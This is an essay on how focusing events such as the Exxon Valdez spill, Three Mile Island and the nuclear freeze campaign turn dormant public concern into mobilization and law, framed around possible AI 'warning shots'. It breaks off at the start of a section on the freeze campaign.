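# Focusing events: how latent public concern becomes political mobilization, and what this implies for AI

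## Focusing events, policy windows and dormant concern

A focusing event is a sudden, rare event that does harm, or shows that harm is possible, and that the public and policy makers learn about at roughly the same time. Earthquakes, oil spills and plane crashes are standard examples. The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which set out to explain why Congress takes up some problems and not others. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, later gave the term a definition that researchers could check events against.

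The idea of a focusing event is most useful where many people believe a danger is serious but hardly any of them act on that belief. They tell pollsters they worry, then vote on other issues. This is dormant, or latent, concern. An event sometimes turns it into mobilization, meaning organized action such as joining, donating, protesting, lobbying or voting on the issue, and sometimes into law, though quite often neither happens. People who debate the risks of artificial intelligence call an event that might have this effect a "warning shot", meaning a limited harm or near miss that raises concern about a larger danger. Before that phrase was in use, Kingdon held that a disaster can serve as a warning of worse to come, as Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revisits both men's theories.

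### Stated concern and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to the other things they care about. It can be close to zero even for an issue that worries almost everybody, so pollsters need separate questions to measure salience and concern.

Pollsters measure stated concern with closed rating questions, which ask whether people are very, somewhat, not much or not at all worried about an issue. The interviewer brings the subject up, and respondents don't have to choose between issues, so they can say they are "very worried" about this one and the next ten too. Pollsters usually measure salience with an open question about the most important problem facing the country, which Gallup has asked Americans for decades. Respondents get no list, so an issue registers only if it is already on their minds and they consider it more important than other issues.

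Far more people may worry about a problem than name it as the most important one. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults to name the most important problem, and 20 (2%) say accidents at chemical plants. She also asks how worried they are about such accidents, and 700 (70%) say "very" or "somewhat". These answers are consistent, because even if all 20 are among the worried 700, the other 680 can be worried about accidents and still put another problem first, such as prices or immigration. Now suppose a plant explodes, and a month later 74% say they are worried and 15% name chemical accidents first. A newspaper that had asked only how worried people were would report that opinion had barely moved, even though the number putting the issue first had risen more than sevenfold. A year later, 73% might still be worried, but only 3% might name chemical accidents first.

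The open question also has faults. It usually records one answer per person, so it misses an issue that half the country ranks second, and an issue can fall in the rankings because petrol became expensive, even if people are still just as worried about it. Some pollsters compromise by offering a list of issues or by asking how important each one is to the respondent's vote. Because these questions name the issues, they tend to produce higher figures than the open one.

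The third kind of evidence is behavior, such as votes, donations, memberships, attendance at protests and letters to legislators. Behavior is harder to fake than an answer to a pollster, but it depends on opportunity as well as concern. People cannot vote on an issue when both candidates take the same position, or join an organization that does not exist, so inactivity is weak evidence of indifference.

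Many Americans have had this sort of concern about the environment. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* describes large majorities, in every class and social group, who were deeply committed to a safe environment and wanted the federal government to play a substantial role. Most people nonetheless did not know the arguments for or against the bill to reauthorize Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They agreed on the goal and left the means to their representatives, who were therefore free to do a great deal or very little.

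Officials have limited attention. The agenda is the set of issues that they, legislators or the media are attending to at a given time, and it is small compared with the number of problems in the world. Cairney (2011), in the chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, puts the ratio at one issue in focus to 99 ignored. Specialist officials and a few interest groups handle most of the rest, working on many subjects at once and out of public view. They can keep outsiders away by presenting a problem as dull, too technical, or already solved except for the details. If they succeed for long enough, they hold what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed punctuated equilibrium theory, call a policy monopoly, which means they control who takes part and how everybody understands the issue. Policy then changes little for years. When outside attention breaks in, the issue moves up to senior politicians,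 who deal with a few things at a time and hear from many more participants, and change can be abrupt. A policy monopoly can last a long time despite public worry, because worry alone does not bring in new participants.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon built his theory from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He started from the "garbage can" model of organizations, which, as Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats problems, solutions and decision makers as separate things that combine unpredictably. Policies therefore often begin with somebody who has had a solution for years and is looking for a problem to attach it to, rather than with a government that notices a problem and then looks for a solution.

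Kingdon described three streams that run through the political system more or less independently.

The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about them through feedback on existing programs and through indicators, which are statistics, such as accident rates or case counts, that show a problem changing gradually. Kingdon thought that this was often not enough and that problems "need a little push", which focusing events supply.

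The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists in agencies, universities, legislative staffs and lobby groups draft and argue over, mostly out of public view. A proposal is more likely to succeed if it is technically feasible, fits prevailing values and does not cost too much.

The politics stream consists of which parties hold power, what organized interests want, and the national mood. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines the national mood as elected officials' perception of what the public prefers. Dormant concern, even if 70% of people report it in a poll, therefore enters the politics stream only so far as politicians notice it and believe it will help or hurt them. They also notice selectively. Signé reports that Schiff (2024), in work on social media and Congress, found that public attention to AI led legislators' attention only where the public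 was discussing economic effects. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, although legislators were themselves paying more attention to ethics.

A policy window opens when the three streams come together, and it closes quickly. A policy entrepreneur joins the streams by investing time, money or reputation in attaching a prepared proposal to a problem at the right moment. In the invented case of the chemical plant, the explosion supplies the problem. Suppose that a group of engineers has spent six years drafting an inspection law, and that the committee chair's party has just won an election promising safer workplaces. If the engineers reach the chair within weeks, a law is possible. Without the draft, the committee would hold hearings and commission a study. If the other party had won the election, the draft would go unused.

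Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues (2015) that divides Kingdon's single window into two. In the agenda window, entrepreneurs couple a problem with a policy, which results in a worked-out proposal. The proposal then needs a decision window, in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether it is adopted. This helps explain why, after disasters, an issue very often dominates the news and the legislature but no law passes.

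Kingdon used the term "focusing event" broadly, to cover disasters and other crises that draw attention to a problem, symbols that suddenly catch on, and policy makers' personal experiences. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to represent how expensive machines were driving up the cost of American medicine. It became a symbol without any particular event. People already vaguely sensed that costs were out of hand, and the scanner gave them a simple image of the problem. Kingdon thought such symbols reinforce something already under way and seldom start it.

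Crises are more forceful. Kingdon wrote that they can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda". One reason is that they concentrate harm in a single place and moment. Car accidents kill more people than plane crashes, but a few at a time and all over the country. Events close together in time also add up. Every mention of aviation accidents in Kingdon's interviews with transport experts came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year. But Kingdon did not think a crisis was sufficient without what he called an accompaniment, an existing idea or worry.

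### Birkland's narrower definition

The concept of a focusing event is hard to test when it includes an earthquake, a medical scanner and a senator's illness. Birkland (1997) narrowed it to something researchers can test in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo and colleagues call the book the gold standard among students of disaster policy and quote its five-part definition in full.

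A focusing event is sudden. Experts may know that tankers run aground and faults slip, but they cannot predict when or where, and politicians and general reporters are not expecting the event. Nobody can plan around a focusing event, so rallies, elections and other occasions that political actors schedule do not qualify.

A focusing event is relatively rare. Birkland later added that events may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent.

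A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The second half of this criterion covers near misses, and therefore warning shots. A near miss is a weaker case in practice, though, because people can dispute whether the greater harm was ever close to happening.

A focusing event harms, or could harm, a definable place or "community of interest", such as a stretch of coast or an airline's passengers. The people affected have a reason to organize and a claim to sympathy, and reporters know whom to interview.

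Finally, policy makers and the public learn of the event virtually at once. An agency therefore has to explain what went wrong while the public is watching, without having had a month to prepare its account.

Epidemics are hard to classify under these criteria because most build up over weeks or months through indicators such as case counts. DeLeo and colleagues judge that COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition, despite its effect on the agenda, but they concede that there is no clear dividing line. When case counts rise fast enough, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, an epidemic can affect a legislature much as a sudden disaster does.

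Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell on the day how much attention an event will draw, or for how long. His theory works backwards from results, which he generally looks for in the two years after the event. The word "potential" also guards against a circular argument. If only the disasters that changed policy counted as focusing events, "focusing events change policy" would be true by definition. Counting every event that meets the criteria avoids this by including the many after which little happened.

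In the 2019 paper, Birkland goes further and proposes dropping Kingdon's three-part definition. He would keep the term "focusing event" only for sudden, harmful and unexpected events. He argues that the other two parts, a symbol catching on and a politician's private experience, do not occur at a definable time and place and work differently from such events. Advocates constantly produce and circulate symbols, whereas an oil spill happens whether or not anyone wants it. Two related theories use broader categories. In the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which studies groups and officials who share beliefs about a policy and work together over years, "external shocks" include recessions and swings in public opinion. Punctuated equilibrium theory also allows for court rulings.

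Birkland's restriction seems right for measuring the effects of disasters. But a peace campaign, or the launch of a computer program that impresses and alarms people, can also put an issue on the agenda, and a study limited to accidents would miss it. It makes sense to keep the narrow definition of "focusing event" and to examine these other cases as things that may have had the same effect.

The same paper also withdraws part of Birkland's earlier theory. He had supposed that an event clarifies what went wrong and so narrows the argument about what to do. The attacks of September 11, 2001 did not narrow it. The hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock, and Congress dealt with both problems. But the attacks also revived a wide range of other aviation security proposals, from bomb detectors to controls on airport employees, and most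 of them were older than the attacks. The first large law, the USA Patriot Act, consisted mainly of criminal-justice and intelligence measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was not created until more than a year afterwards, well after people with prepared proposals had acted.

Birkland derives a sequence from cases like this, as a set of hypotheses still to be tested. In this sequence, explanations and proposals multiply in the first days. Participants then drop some of them as they find that they are unconstitutional, unaffordable or have little chance of passing in the current legislature.

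### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Twelve years before Kingdon's book, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that most American domestic problems pass through five stages, nearly always in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not interested. Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse at this point than when the public notices them, so attention is a poor guide to severity. The second stage, "alarmed discovery", often follows a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, and the public becomes confident that the country can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people realize what a solution would cost and that the problem results partly from things that benefit many of them, as smog results from the cars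 they like to drive. Interest then declines because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others are bored. By then, a newer issue is usually entering the alarmed discovery stage. In the post-problem stage, the issue receives less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these share three features to some degree. First, the people who suffer from the problem are a minority, usually under 15% of the population. Second, their suffering comes from arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them, so reporters gradually stop covering it once there are no more dramatic pictures.

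Birkland borrows the term "alarmed discovery" from Downs and agrees that the alarm wears off. DeLeo and colleagues say the two differ over what remains, because Birkland thinks an event can produce lasting changes in institutions and attitudes, as when the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The difference is one of degree, since Downs himself wrote that the agencies and programs created at the peak "almost always persist", and that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than those that have not. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea and found that organizational activity in government peaks during or immediately after the peak in public concern, which fits both accounts. The timing does not show whether public concern caused the government activity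 or the reverse, since a government that sets up agencies also gives the public a reason to think about the subject.

Downs and Birkland probably differ more in how they explain the decline in public concern. In Downs's account, the public loses interest more or less on its own as it recognizes the costs of change. Birkland adds organized opponents who know this will happen. They defend existing policy by delaying action until discussion turns to costs, while advocates of change hurry to attach their proposal to the event before the alarm fades.

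Neither theory does much to explain why a particular citizen joins a movement. Sociologists who study social movements use the term "moral shock" for an unexpected event or piece of news that outrages a person so much that she becomes inclined toward political action, whether or not she knows anyone in the movement.

### Five questions for comparing cases

An oil spill, a school shooting, an epidemic and a piece of software seem to have little in common, so comparing their political effects requires asking the same questions about each.

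- What was the event? Birkland's five criteria give the test, and it is worth recording which of them a case fails. If something that fails two or three of them still led to mass mobilization or a law, then those features are not necessary for the result.

- How much concern existed before it, and of what kind? The answer should give stated concern and salience separately wherever polls allow. Signé, summarizing Birkland's work of 1998, notes that the same event can affect the agenda differently depending on how much public interest was already there, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organized groups stand ready to act.

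- Who had a proposal ready? A demand that "something must be done" does not count. A draft bill does, or a rule that an agency had already worked out, together with someone who had the persistence and the access to carry it to the people who decide.

- Who resisted, and by what means? Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event groups often work actively to expand the issue or to contain it. Issue containment is the effort by defenders of existing policy to keep an event from widening into a demand for change. They may call the event a freak occurrence, insist on waiting for the facts, or move the discussion into a technical committee. On bitterly contested subjects, DeLeo and colleagues add, each side may flood the debate with its own account of the problem in order to crowd out the other.

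- What followed in attention, in mobilization and in law? These need separate answers, because each can happen without the next. News stories, hearings and bills introduced measure attention. Membership, money, marches and votes measure mobilization. For law, one has to ask whether the measure binds anybody and whether the money continued. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new statute is no proof that anyone learned from the disaster, since many of them only send more funds to existing programs.

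An issue counts as a political priority here when it decides votes, takes up legislative time and leads to binding measures or sustained spending. Few events make an issue a priority, and even when one appears to, it is often hard to tell how much the event contributed. In Birkland's view, focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new politics by themselves. Testing a claim that an event caused a law therefore requires examining what legislators, advocates and voters were doing in the years before the event.

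## Oil spills, earthquakes and Three Mile Island: what followed in Congress

In a 1998 study, Birkland used published congressional testimony to find out whether disasters change what people argue about in Washington. He coded every witness who testified on earthquakes and hurricanes between 1960 and 1990, on oil spills between 1968 and 1990, and on nuclear power between 1977 and 1990. For each witness, he recorded the topic, the group the witness came from, and the tone of the testimony on a scale from −1 (critical) to +1 (supportive). He could then compare testimony about a particular disaster with testimony about the subject in general.

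If 100 people testify and each scores −1, 0 or +1 on this scale, an average of −0.46 means that critics outnumber supporters by 46, and an average of −0.06 means a margin of 6.

| Subject | Years | Mean tone, testimony tied to an event | Mean tone, other testimony | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spills | 1968–1990 | −0.46 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Earthquakes | 1960–1990 | −0.42 | −0.06 | −0.36 |
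| Hurricanes | 1960–1990 | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Nuclear power | 1977–1990 | 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Witnesses who talked about a particular oil spill or earthquake were far more critical than witnesses who did not. On hurricanes and nuclear power, witnesses were almost equally critical whether or not they talked about a particular event. About 39% of the testimony on oil concerned a particular event, compared with 17% of the testimony on nuclear power, even though the nuclear hearings covered both Three Mile Island and the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986.

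### Two contrasts

Earthquakes and hurricanes both wreck American towns, but they have had different effects on Congress. Birkland attributes this to an organized coalition that formed around earthquakes but not hurricanes. Seismologists and structural engineers had worked together for years on building standards and research funding, and in 1977 they got a federal earthquake program. After the next earthquake, they could tell a committee which buildings had failed and what the government should have done about them. After a hurricane, officials of the damaged state wanted relief money, and once they had it they had little reason to return to Washington with a plan for other states.

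The hurricane figures also fit this account. Even when they had no storm to discuss, hurricane witnesses were fairly critical, and more so than earthquake witnesses with no earthquake to discuss (−0.23 against −0.06), but a storm did not make them any more critical.

Other explanations are possible. Hurricanes have a season, and forecasters usually see them coming days ahead, so they are less sudden than earthquakes and officials have more time to prepare what they will say. It is also hard to know whether the coalition or its influence came first, because earlier earthquakes helped bring the coalition together. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 gave engineers in California much to work on, and the federal program followed six years later.

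The oil and nuclear industries both had lobbyists and organized opponents, so the presence of a coalition cannot explain the difference between oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland attributes it to visible harm. An oil spill leaves black beaches and dead birds, and anyone can see that something has gone wrong. Radiation is invisible, so people learn that they may have been exposed from officials and experts, who may disagree. Any illness would appear years later, among many illnesses with other causes.

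According to the publisher's summary of *After Disaster*, nuclear politics was already highly polarized when Three Mile Island happened, and this also limited the results. The effect of polarization is hard to separate from that of visibility, because when the harm is uncertain, people on each side can fit the accident to what they already believed. Four subjects are too few to show which mattered more, since each pair differs in more than one way. Tanker accidents were also frequent, so people testifying about oil had many more events to choose from.

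Testimony is also a limited measure. Committee chairs choose the witnesses, so a chair who wants a harsh hearing can arrange one. Critics have more reason than defenders to bring up a disaster, so some of the 0.40 gap for oil may come from critics mentioning a spill when there is one, without anyone having changed their mind. The average also doesn't show how divided the witnesses were. An average of −0.46 could come from 73 critics and 27 supporters, or from 46 critics and 54 people who took no side. Above all, committees can hear critical witnesses year after year without Congress passing anything, as happened with oil spills until 1990.

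### How industries contained accidents

After an accident, the industry responsible also sends people to testify, and the nuclear figures look like the result of successful issue containment. Testimony that mentioned the accidents had an average tone of 0.04. It would have been strongly negative if only critics had brought them up, so witnesses who supported nuclear power must have talked about the accidents at least as much as its opponents did.

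The reactor at Three Mile Island had shut down, and the industry's defenders could argue that this showed the safety system working. The immediate causes were a stuck valve, gauges that operators misread and some bad decisions, which seemed to call for better instruments and training rather than for closing other plants. Before the end of 1979 the utilities had set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to raise operating standards. A utility executive could therefore agree with a committee that the accident was serious and still tell it that the industry was dealing with the causes.

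After a spill, oil companies could hardly claim that the system had worked, but they had more room to argue about the remedy, including how much a shipowner should pay, whether a state could demand more than federal law did, and whether tankers needed a second hull. A legislator could be furious about a spill and have no opinion on any of these questions. *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, an article in the advocacy newsletter Environment Hawaii, describes the industry's resistance to double hulls.

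The industry's other method was delay, which works only if nothing else goes wrong before the alarm fades. In June 1990, *Watching Washington: Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) reported in an oil industry journal that the industry's lobbyists had expected delay to help them, but it had only allowed time for more tanker accidents.

### Fourteen years of failed oil spill bills

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The spill meets all five of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. Seventeen months later President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, though most of the law's main ideas were much older than the spill.

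The best account of the bill's earlier history is *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989), an article published while the bill was still before Congress. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, had sponsored the first bill in 1975 and by 1989 chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, which was in charge of the legislation. He was not a neutral observer, but he recorded the votes and the failures in detail.

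Congress had already legislated on oil spills. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 29 million gallons off Britain in 1967, and an offshore well blew out near Santa Barbara, California, in 1969, in view of television cameras. A 1970 law made spillers liable for cleanup costs, up to a limit, and set up a small federal fund. Other laws followed for the Alaska pipeline, deepwater ports and offshore drilling, each with its own fund and limits. Donaldson (1992), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, describes a further obstacle for people seeking compensation. An 1851 statute let shipowners cap their liability at the vessel's value after the accident, which could be very little for a wrecked tanker, plus its freight.

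The comprehensive bill was meant to replace this patchwork. Its basic design hardly changed after 1975. A spiller would pay up to a limit regardless of fault, and the rest would come from a fund that the oil industry paid into through a small fee on each barrel. Jones's committee approved a version in every Congress from then on. The House passed one in five Congresses and the Senate passed one in 1978 and 1986, but the two chambers never agreed on the same text.

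The main dispute was over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state law. Coastal states had written their own liability rules and built up their own cleanup funds. Jones wanted a single national system, partly because it would be easier for shippers and insurers. Many senators wanted to let states be stricter. The Senate's 1986 bill, sponsored by George Mitchell of Maine, overrode no state law and set no limit on shipowners' liability.

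Several enormous spills during these years did not end the dispute. The *Argo Merchant* leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in the winter of 1976–77, and the House passed its bill in September 1977 by 322 to 59. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978. In 1979 a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, began a nine-month leak that released at least 125 million gallons, more than eleven times what the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. Size was not decisive, since Congress still had not passed the bill by 1980. The two biggest spills were in foreign waters, and the *Argo Merchant* was 27 miles offshore, so none of them hit an American community as directly as the *Exxon Valdez* spill later did in Alaska.

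Another disaster set the bill back. After residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that they were living on a chemical dump, Congress hurried to pass a hazardous waste law in 1980. Jones's allies attached their bill to it, but House and Senate negotiators removed the oil provisions, and Senate leaders promised to deal with them in the next Congress. Then the Republicans won the Senate, so the leaders who had made the promise no longer controlled the schedule. The new Reagan administration opposed the bill until 1984. The waste law became known as "Superfund", a name supporters of the oil bill had first used for their own fund.

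Small pieces of the bill survived. In 1986 Congress enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the fund, but the tax would start only if the rest of the bill became law by a deadline, which Congress later moved to the end of 1990. Jones introduced his latest version, H.R. 1465, on March 16, 1989, according to a timeline of the law in *30 Years Ago*, from NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency. The *Exxon Valdez* hit the reef eight days later.

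### What the *Exxon Valdez* changed

By then Congress had a draft, a tax waiting to start and a committee chairman who had worked on the subject for fourteen years. The politics had also become more favorable before the spill. Mitchell, the main defender of state laws, had become Senate majority leader in January, which gave him control of the schedule. There was also a new president, who sent Congress his own liability bill in May, as he recalled in the *Statement on Signing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They might have reached a deal in 1989 or 1990 without a spill, but the lack of one in the previous fourteen years is a reason to doubt it.

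The spill made the defects in existing law easy to explain. In June 1989 the general federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million, while Exxon had already spent more than $200 million cleaning up the Sound. NOAA also stresses the effect of pictures showing oil-covered birds and sea otters, and workers in plastic suits scrubbing rocks.

Within about 24 hours on June 23 and 24, three more vessels spilled oil, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in the approaches to Houston. Each spill was about 300,000 gallons or less, far smaller than the one in Alaska, but they happened near large populations and in the constituencies of many more members of Congress. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article for shippers, attribute the eventual unanimous vote to these three spills as well as to the *Exxon Valdez*. Jones noticed that his colleagues now talked about what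 had happened in Alaska, Narragansett Bay, the Delaware and the Houston Ship Channel rather than what might happen.

*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990: Legislation in the Wake of a Crisis*, an article in the legal journal *Natural Resources and Environment*, describes an old stalemate that seemed to vanish overnight. That was true of the decision to pass a law. The Senate passed its bill in August 1989, and the House passed H.R. 1465 in November by 375 to 5. But members still disagreed about what the law should contain, and negotiators from the two chambers made little progress for months. Mulkern, looking back in Greenwire in 2010, found that the law took almost a year and a half even though Democrats, Republicans, environmental groups and the industry had all agreed that one was necessary.

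Preemption was again the hardest part. In June 1989 Jones's committee had voted 26 to 16 for his version, which overrode state liability laws. The full House later rejected preemption, so the spill, or the anger that followed it, seems to have changed votes on the issue that had blocked the bill. The dispute then shifted to two international oil spill treaties, which the House wanted to put into effect and Mitchell successfully opposed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported his argument that the treaties' real purpose was to override federal and state law, and that they would shift costs from those responsible for a spill to American taxpayers.

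The final terms were stricter than those of the failed bills. Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for US* lists a $1 billion cleanup fund, half of which could go to a single spill, and unlimited liability for spillers who were grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. The fund in the 1976 bill would have held $200 million. Most oil tankers and barges would also need double hulls. In August 1990 the Senate approved the final text 99 to 0 and the House 360 to 0.

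The spill probably made continued failure to pass a bill embarrassing. For fourteen years members could hold out for their preferred version because few voters would notice if the bill died. After the Alaska spill, and certainly after the summer of 1989, they had to compromise or explain why there was no law. This effect was large, but it depended on a bill that people had already argued over line by line. Without a draft, Congress would have had to begin in 1989 with the study that the Attorney General had finished in 1975.

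Even so, the public took little notice of the details. Moorman and Stone remark that the Act itself got little coverage in the general press, though it greatly increased what a shipper might have to pay. The deadlines were also far off. Environment Hawaii calculated that the first ship would probably sail under an approved emergency plan in August 1993, more than four years after the spill.

A bigger and equally visible spill does not reliably have the same result. In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers, and its well released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. People who had worked on the 1990 law told Mulkern that summer that political conditions were more difficult than under Bush. Congress eventually passed a law directing most of the fines to the Gulf states, but never a comprehensive safety law like the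 1990 one.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, began on March 28, 1979. Part of the reactor core melted, and radioactive gas escaped. More than 100,000 people fled their homes, according to Missouri Western State University's *Walter Cronkite* (2016), a teaching handout on the television coverage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, maintained that the release did not threaten health, but many residents and activists did not believe it.

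The Three Mile Island accident easily satisfies Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and it immediately drew national attention. *Harrisburg*, a newspaper column by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, shows how an advocate tries to expand an issue. Nader moved quickly from one damaged plant to the dangers and costs of the whole industry, and to the magazines that had promoted it. He complained that he had urged the editor of *Time* to run a cover story on the nuclear controversy almost six years earlier, and that the magazine ran one only after the accident.

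The figures show that such efforts had little effect on average in congressional testimony. Birkland contrasts the concrete results of the *Exxon Valdez* spill with the weaker results of Three Mile Island. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, treats the accident as a warning shot that worked, because the public became much more worried about nuclear safety and successfully demanded stricter regulation.

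Both can be right, because they concern different institutions. The NRC already had the power to shut plants and withhold licenses. It closed several plants at once and for a time licensed no new reactors. None of this required a new statute, so a study of hearings would largely miss it. In the oil case, only Congress could raise the limits on liability or create a billion-dollar fund. An event's apparent effect therefore depends partly on whether someone in government already has the power to act on it.

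Nuclear power in the United States was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. Stricter rules after 1979 added to the decline by making plants slower and more expensive to build. The teaching handout credits the accident with letting environmentalists win the battle over nuclear energy, but the earlier cancellations make that claim less convincing.

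The accident had its strongest effect on the people who lived nearby. The sociologist Edward Walsh began studying them soon afterwards, when many researchers on social movements thought grievances explained very little. Under their theory, known as resource mobilization, every society has plenty of discontented people, and protest depends on whether somebody has the money, organization and time to bring them together. Walsh argued in a 1981 article that discontent is not always constant, because an accident can create a "suddenly imposed grievance" among people who had none. Around Three Mile Island, people who had paid little attention to the plant were now attending meetings about it.

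Beverly Hess, a Quaker, lived with her husband 15 miles downwind of Three Mile Island. They feared that the accident would contaminate the Susquehanna River and that they might never be able to return to their house. According to Friends Journal, they and other residents founded the Susquehanna Valley Alliance.

Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) used surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four protest organizations that formed in response to the Three Mile Island accident. They found two different paths into protest. In two of the communities, organizers relied less on established social networks to find recruits. Studies usually find that people join movements through friends who already belong, but a severe enough shock can apparently turn dormant concern into activism even among people who have no such friends.

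Walsh did not think a grievance was enough, though. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a report on how citizens might organize around radioactive waste sites, draws on his work to argue that groups form more easily where a protest ideology already exists and people have resources they can redirect. Both were available in 1979. The national movement against nuclear power had started several years earlier, in opposition to a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where the main group was the Clamshell Alliance (Adair, *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, 2001). Days after the accident, 2,500 people gathered on Boston Common for a Clamshell rally (*Boston Nuclear Fallout*, The Harvard Crimson). Organizers could not have assembled them so quickly if they had needed to found an organization first. The protests culminated in a rally in New York City that drew more than 200,000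 people.

Chernobyl tests Walsh's idea because the same accident alarmed several countries at once. Protest afterwards differed considerably between Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Objective conditions explained little of the difference, and how people in each country already understood nuclear power mattered more. This is evidence against the strong version of the theory, in which a sudden grievance produces protest more or less by itself. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which the grievance adds people and urgency to a movement that can use them. Researchers have since moved somewhat closer to Walsh's view. Almeida (2019) cites a growing body of work since the late 1990s that treats threats and worsening conditions as major causes of mobilization.

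Even near the plant, many people who shared the activists' objections left the work to them. *To Fukushima with love*, a study of 31 long-term activists at Three Mile Island, found that anger, a sense of moral obligation and loyalty to one another had kept them active for more than three decades. One of the local groups' main aims had been to stop the utility from restarting the plant's undamaged reactor. They and the regulators kept it shut for six years, but the NRC then allowed it to restart, and it was producing electricity again by the end of 1985.

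## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1979–1984

The nuclear freeze campaign became far larger than the organizing by residents after the accident at Three Mile Island, even though no accident prompted it. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Americans had known for decades what a nuclear war would do. Yet between 1980 and 1984 millions of them marched, signed petitions or voted for a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

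### What Americans feared, and how seldom they mentioned it

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies by psychologists and pollsters. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans thought their own chances of surviving one were poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske points out that people were in effect giving themselves a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, and that a cancer patient with those odds would be very upset. Yet most adults seldom thought about nuclear war. They reported fear when an interviewer raised the subject, but hardly any wrote to a legislator, gave money to an antinuclear group or signed a petition.

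This is an almost pure case of dormant concern, and the pattern also appears in unprompted answers. When researchers asked college students about their concerns without mentioning nuclear war, about 8% brought it up in 1965 and about 18% in 1986. The figure for all adults was probably lower, since students reported more distress about nuclear war than their parents did. Survey methodologists were also interested in the gap between how many people worried about nuclear war and how many mentioned it, and *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) used nuclear war to study salience through open questions.

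Polls of the time differ on how likely Americans thought nuclear war was. In September 1981 Gallup found that 70% considered it a real possibility, but only 30% thought the chances were "good" or "certain". These figures come from *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022), a book review by a peace scholar who ran the disarmament group SANE in the 1980s. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) cites another poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. That result is hard to reconcile with the surveys in Fiske's review, where the average person thought a war within ten years fairly unlikely. The poll's wording may partly explain the difference.

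The fear also long predated the campaign. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes several cycles of activism and passivity, including a long quiet period from 1963, when a treaty moved nuclear tests underground, to the late 1970s. Over those decades, people grew more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, but their other beliefs about it hardly changed. The cycles therefore cannot simply reflect how terrible people thought a war would be.

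### From a four-page proposal to ten state ballots

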